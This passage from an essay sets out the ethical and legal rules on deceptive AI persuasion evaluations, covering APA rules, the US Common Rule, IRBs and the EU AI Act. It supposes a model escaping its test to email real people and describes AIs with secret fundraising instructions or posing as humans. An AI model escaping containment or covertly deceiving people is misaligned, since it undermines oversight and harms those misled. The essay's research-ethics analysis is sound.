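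Some institutions already recognise duties to people who never agreed to take part. The University of Basel (2025) adopted rules for its research ethics committee that cover "directly or indirectly affected third parties" as well as participants. An AI evaluator's most important duty is to prevent harm to third parties. For example, the evaluator can test a form-filling model on a copy of a website, so that no false tip reaches anyone. If the evaluation needs the live internet, the evaluator can block the model from submitting anything until a person has approved it.

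When prevention fails, evaluators' first priority should be to act quickly, because a false tip can waste police time from the day it arrives. Within hours or days, they should check the model's records, contact the people affected directly, tell them exactly which message was false, and offer to pay for any time or money they lost. A public report is useful to other developers, but the officer who reads the tips may never see it.

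The evaluator should also let these people decide what happens to any information the model collected about them because, unlike study volunteers, they never agreed to provide data. If a model escapes its test and emails someone who replies, the evaluator should delete the reply unless that person agrees to let the evaluator keep it or it is needed to investigate the incident.

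## What do the rules allow, and who checks?

The University of Zurich's ethics committee could only advise the Reddit researchers, who went ahead anyway. A US committee can refuse a federally funded study, while a private company may not have to ask anyone. What evaluators may hide from participants therefore depends partly on who employs them, who pays for the study and where the participants live.

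### The psychologists' code

The best-known professional rule is standard 8.07 of the American Psychological Association's *Ethical Principles of Psychologists and Code of Conduct* (2017). Psychologists may use deception only if they have determined that the study's significant value justifies it and that no effective honest method is feasible. They may not deceive people about research reasonably expected to cause physical pain or severe emotional distress. They must also explain the deception as early as feasible, and no later than the end of data collection, and let participants withdraw their data.

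Um writes in a summary of the standard that psychologists should look for honest methods that are "equally effective", but the code's own wording, as it appears in Radford University's *Deception in Research*, is just "effective". For example, an evaluator could run an honest study and correct its result with a published estimate of what disguise adds. This is slightly less precise than deceiving people, so it isn't equally effective, but it may well be effective. If it is, the evaluator should use it under the code's wording.

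The limit on distress is weaker than it looks because it depends on what psychologists can reasonably expect. Hardly anyone has measured how people react when a friend they made in a study turns out to be an AI, so a psychologist could sincerely expect no severe distress. The deadline for telling participants the truth is also generous. Kleinert and colleagues emailed German students about their invented partners two weeks after it had passed. But even if they had met the deadline by sending the email on the last day of data collection, the first participants would have waited more than three months.

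The code binds psychologists in their professional work, and the association can expel members who break it. A computer scientist who runs the same experiment is not bound unless their employer has adopted the same conditions, as Radford University has. The code also lets psychologists decide whether their own deception is necessary, so it works best alongside review by an independent committee.

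### Two routes through the Common Rule

The Common Rule is the US federal policy on research with human participants, and its text is in the eCFR's *Protection of Human Subjects*, an online collection of federal regulations. Researchers must normally explain a study's purposes and give people the information that a reasonable person would want before deciding whether to take part. Those who want to mislead participants can ask an IRB to alter or waive these requirements. The IRB must find and document that:

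1. the research involves no more than minimal risk;
2. researchers could not practicably carry it out without the waiver or alteration;
3. if the research uses identifiable private information, it could not practicably use that information in any other form;
4. the waiver or alteration will not adversely affect participants' rights and welfare;
5. participants will receive additional pertinent information afterwards, whenever appropriate.

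Minimal risk means harm or discomfort no greater than people ordinarily encounter in daily life or in routine examinations and tests. Most persuasion evaluations can meet this standard, since daily life already includes advertising, flattery and scam messages. But if chatbots make ordinary life more manipulative, the same definition will permit more manipulative experiments.

The condition about rights is harder to apply. If people have a right not to be deceived, as Um argues, every deceptive study affects it, and no IRB could approve one. IRBs do approve such studies, so they must be reading the condition more narrowly. SACHRP, a committee that advises the US health department on research protections, observed under an earlier version of the rule that IRBs "struggle to interpret" the criteria for a full waiver.

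When an IRB alters consent rather than waiving it, researchers can omit or change standard items, such as the study's purposes, but they must still tell participants whatever a reasonable person would want to know. Only a full waiver removes that duty. An IRB can therefore alter consent to allow a cover story that few people would mind, but to let researchers hide a fact that matters to participants, it has to waive consent altogether, which removes more of their protection.

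Some universities have stricter rules. According to the University of Arizona's *Deception and Incomplete Disclosure* (2024), researchers should not deceive people about anything that would affect their willingness to take part. The University of Maine's *Deception & Incomplete Disclosure in Human Subjects Research Guidance* has a similar rule. A researcher at either university would have trouble getting approval to pass an AI off as a person in a conversation about someone's marriage, even if the study met the federal conditions.

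The other route is an exemption for what the Common Rule calls benign behavioral interventions. These are brief, harmless and painless activities for adults, such as playing an online game or dividing a small sum of money with someone else. They must be unlikely to have a significant lasting effect, and researchers must have no reason to think participants will find them offensive or embarrassing. Researchers must protect participants' privacy, for example by not recording who they are. If the study deceives participants about its "nature or purposes", it is exempt only if they are first told that they will be unaware of these or misled about them, and then agree to take part.

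In recommendations published by the US health department (HHS, 2017), SACHRP interpreted "brief" in the exemption as lasting from a few minutes to a few hours, all on one day. The week-long romance-scam experiment and the month of chats with Day would therefore be too long to qualify. A dating-app simulation in which a member of the research team poses as a prospective date and rejects each student would not qualify either. Although the students would know that researchers were withholding information, SACHRP expected many to feel ashamed and humiliated when they were rejected and again when they learned the truth. An evaluation that creates a false friendship between a participant and an AI is likely to meet the same objection.

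SACHRP was less demanding about the warning. In another example, restaurant customers agree to complete a survey and learn only that "certain aspects of the research" will be revealed at the end. SACHRP counted this as telling them that the research included deception. The consent form in *The Hidden Puppet Master* probably met that standard, although nothing in it suggested that anyone might mislead participants.

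Another example shows how easily people overlook a deception. Students try to solve a word puzzle that has no solution, so that researchers can time how long they persist. SACHRP considered the study exempt if the students agreed to take part and the data were anonymous, and did not ask for any warning about deception. But the study deceives students by leading them to believe the puzzle can be solved. A reviewer who misses this could also miss the deception in a study that uses a simulated AI.

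The words "nature or purposes" leave some doubt about whether participants must be warned about other lies. SACHRP reads the rule as requiring prior agreement whenever exempt research involves deception. This is more sensible than a narrower reading, under which a researcher could argue that a fake charity concerns neither the nature nor the purposes of the study and so needs no warning. Participants would then have to be warned about a harmless cover story but not about a lie that affects their money.

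The table compares the conditions that matter most for a deceptive evaluation.

| | Psychologists' code | Common Rule: waiver or alteration | Common Rule: exemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must an honest method be impractical? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Must participants know beforehand that they will be misled or unaware? | No | No | Yes |
| Must they learn the truth afterwards? | Yes, by the end of data collection | Whenever appropriate | No |
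| Can they withdraw their data? | Yes | Not required | Not required |

### An invented charity goes to the committee

Suppose a team at an American university has a federal grant to study whether chatbots can talk people into giving money away. The team recruits 1,000 adults for "a conversation about local issues". Each participant spends ten minutes with an openly labelled AI, which has secret instructions to raise money for Clear Water Now, a charity the team has invented. Participants can then donate any part of a $2 bonus. At the end, the team tells them the truth and pays everyone the full $2.

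The Common Rule applies because the federal government is paying for the study. The study also counts as research, which includes testing and evaluation designed to contribute to general knowledge.

The team first checks whether the study qualifies for the exemption. The participants are adults, the conversation is short, and the software records typed answers without names. Donating part of $2 resembles the regulation's example of dividing a small sum. The main doubt is whether the conversation is benign. It probably is if the AI only gives facts about polluted rivers. If the AI has instructions to make people feel guilty about their children's future, the team has reason to expect that some participants will be upset.

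If the AI sticks to facts, the team can qualify for the exemption by adding one sentence to the consent form: "You will be misled about some parts of this study until it ends." The study may then not need IRB approval, and nobody has to review the reason for using a fake charity. The Common Rule does not specify who decides whether a study is exempt, so that depends on the university's procedures.

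If the team leaves out the warning, it has to ask the IRB to alter or waive consent. The risk is small and the team plans a debriefing, but it cannot show that it needs a fake charity, since Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues used a real one. The IRB should therefore tell the team to find a real rivers charity. It could still let the team leave the AI's goal off the consent form, since people who know the goal are much harder to persuade.

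So the team's fake charity faces a stricter test if the team doesn't warn participants about deception, because people who are warned can refuse to be deceived. But participants' agreement to be deceived doesn't make the deception necessary. If the researchers are psychologists, the exempt version would still break their professional code, because an effective honest method was feasible. The University of Arizona would also require them to explain why no honest method would work.

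Neither the code nor the Common Rule expressly requires researchers to return money that participants gave to a fake cause. An IRB could require it to protect participants' welfare, and should do so before the study starts. In an exempt study, participants may have to rely on the researchers to return the money.

### What an IRB can and cannot do

An IRB has at least five members, including someone whose main concerns are not scientific and someone with no other connection to the institution. Members may not review projects in which they have a conflict of interest. The IRB can approve a study, demand changes or reject it, and university officials cannot approve a study that the IRB has not approved. Researchers must submit proposed changes to the IRB before making them, except in an emergency. Under these rules, the Zurich researchers would not have been allowed to switch to personalised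 arguments without asking the IRB first.

Some low-risk studies, such as routine surveys, go through a quicker procedure in which one experienced member of the review board can approve a project but not reject it. A second reviewer would be useful for deceptive evaluations, since one person may not notice that a consent form contradicts an on-screen instruction.

IRBs weigh the risks to participants against the likely benefits, including the importance of the knowledge gained. But under the Common Rule, they should not count the possible long-range effects of applying that knowledge among the risks. An IRB can therefore consider that a persuasion study may help protect the public, but not that somebody may use its results to build a more manipulative AI.

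The UK AI Security Institute does not share the full set of conversations from the contests between AI and human persuaders, partly because they contain personal data. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues also warn against sharing them because developers could use conversations labelled with how far each person's opinion moved to train more persuasive models.

### Who checks companies and governments?

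The Common Rule covers only research that a US federal department or agency conducts, supports or otherwise regulates. It usually doesn't cover a company that studies chatbots with its own money, or a British university without American funding. It also excludes authorised operational activities that support intelligence, defence or other national security missions, because it doesn't count them as research. An American agency that tested AI persuasion as part of such a mission might not need IRB review.

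Companies can create their own ethics committees. Akbulut and colleagues ran their manipulation study under the supervision of Google DeepMind's Human Behavioural Research Ethics Committee, whose independent chairs make it harder for managers to get a study approved without proper scrutiny. But a company committee protects participants only if it can reject a study the company wants without its chairs risking their positions. Companies could voluntarily adopt the Common Rule's safeguards, including the ban on officials overruling a committee's refusal. They could also publish the committee's reasons for allowing each deception, which would show whether anyone had asked about real charities or a real market replay.

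A company can also work with a university. In 2025, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab reported an IRB-approved four-week trial of how using ChatGPT affected people's loneliness and emotional dependence. A partnership like this brings in reviewers from outside the company, but only for the studies the company chooses to share.

The UK AI Security Institute combines government and university review. Its Research Assurance Board and a University of Oxford ethics committee both approved the contests between AI and human persuaders. Two committees are more likely than one to notice a problem, particularly if they have different expertise. However, these committees were not fully independent of the researchers, several of whom belonged to both institutions.

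Many academic journals provide a further check by asking researchers to name the committee that approved their work. This check happens after the study, too late to protect the participants. It also doesn't affect a company that tests people only to decide whether to release a model and never submits the results to a journal.

### Telling people they are talking to an AI

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required providers of AI systems that interact directly with people to design them so that those people know they are dealing with an AI. A provider is, roughly, an organisation that develops an AI system and supplies it or puts it into use under its own name. The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain that an organisation that builds a chatbot for its own use can be a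 provider. A university that runs an experiment on its own chat platform might therefore be one.

Where Article 50 applies, a debriefing cannot replace disclosure, because people must be told that they are dealing with an AI no later than their first interaction with it. Providers don't have to disclose this when it is already obvious. That exception might excuse an evaluator who says nothing about a chatbot that everyone recognises, but not one who tells participants that their partner is another volunteer.

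The Act excludes AI systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. It also excludes research and testing before a system reaches the market, unless the testing takes place in real-world conditions, meaning outside a laboratory or simulated environment. A chat program that researchers build for one experiment with volunteers is probably excluded, even if a commercial model writes the replies. Using a public chatbot for research does not remove its disclosure duty.

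An experiment like the one on Reddit would be harder to classify in the EU today. The researchers could argue that their accounts existed solely for research. But the accounts would be talking to people on an ordinary forum, and under the Commission's guidelines, one purpose of the disclosure duty is to reduce impersonation and deception. Lifting that duty for research on people who have not agreed to take part would be perverse, because they need it most.

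Researchers outside the EU may also have to comply. The guidelines extend the duty to providers in other countries if people in the EU use their systems' output, though incidental or unforeseeable use should not be enough on its own. An American team that recruits German participants can foresee such use, so it would need to rely on a research exclusion to avoid the duty.

Article 60 of the Act allows providers to test the high-risk systems listed in one of its annexes in the real world, provided that they follow a testing plan. The list includes AI intended to influence elections or how people vote, so it could cover a campaign's persuasive chatbot, but most chatbots are not on it. Under Article 61, participants must give informed consent after learning the nature and objectives of the test. Article 61 has no procedure like the American one for altering consent, so a false cover story is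 very hard to reconcile with it.

The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). This postpones the obligations for high-risk systems, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which reproduces the new text. The regulation also adds *Article 60a*, on real-world testing of AI in certain regulated products, which has little bearing on persuasion evaluations. A summary by the law firm Morais Leitão, *European Parliament approves Digital Omnibus package on AI* (2026), describes the disclosure duties as "largely unchanged".

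One change did affect a related duty to add machine-readable marks to AI-generated content. Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) reports that providers of older systems had until 2 December 2026 to comply. A participant reading a chat message would not see these marks, so they would not reveal whether the chat partner is an AI.

California's bot disclosure law is narrower. As passed in 2018, it prohibits using a bot to mislead a person in California about its artificial identity only if the aim is to deceive them about the content of the communication in order to encourage a purchase or sale or to influence a vote in an election. A study in which a disguised AI argues about college sports would normally fall outside it. An evaluator should get legal advice before having a disguised AI sell real products to Californians or try to sway their votes.

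### Does European law push developers to test on people?

The AI Act also prohibits certain manipulative uses of AI, but only if they cause or are likely to cause significant harm. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess serious risks, and can follow the EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they are doing so. The Code requires its signatories to assess four risks, including harmful manipulation. Its examples of evaluation methods include benchmarks, simulations and studies of what people can do with a model's help, so developers may test on people but do not have to.

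Some indirect pressure to do so remains. Akbulut and colleagues point out that the Act and the Code define harmful manipulation mainly by its outcomes, which a developer cannot observe by reading a model's replies.

But no ethical experiment can cause the significant harm the Act is concerned with. Akbulut and colleagues measured much smaller effects, partly for this reason and partly because a small harm to each person could add up to a large one across society. Developers then have to judge what a lost £1 bonus implies about the risk to someone's life savings. False stakes don't make that judgment easier, because a fake £1 donation is no closer to a ruinous investment than a real one. So although the law gives developers a reason to run studies with human participants, it doesn't give them a reason to use invented charities.

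### The recruitment site's conditions

Recruitment sites can constrain evaluators whom the Common Rule does not cover, because a company that breaks a site's terms may lose access to the site's participants. Prolific lets its members state whether they are willing to join studies that involve deception, and researchers can restrict a study to those who are. A private company with no IRB can use this filter to avoid recruiting people who object to deception.

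The setting probably doesn't satisfy the American exemption, because it doesn't tell a member which studies are deceptive. Researchers who want the exemption should repeat the warning on the consent form.
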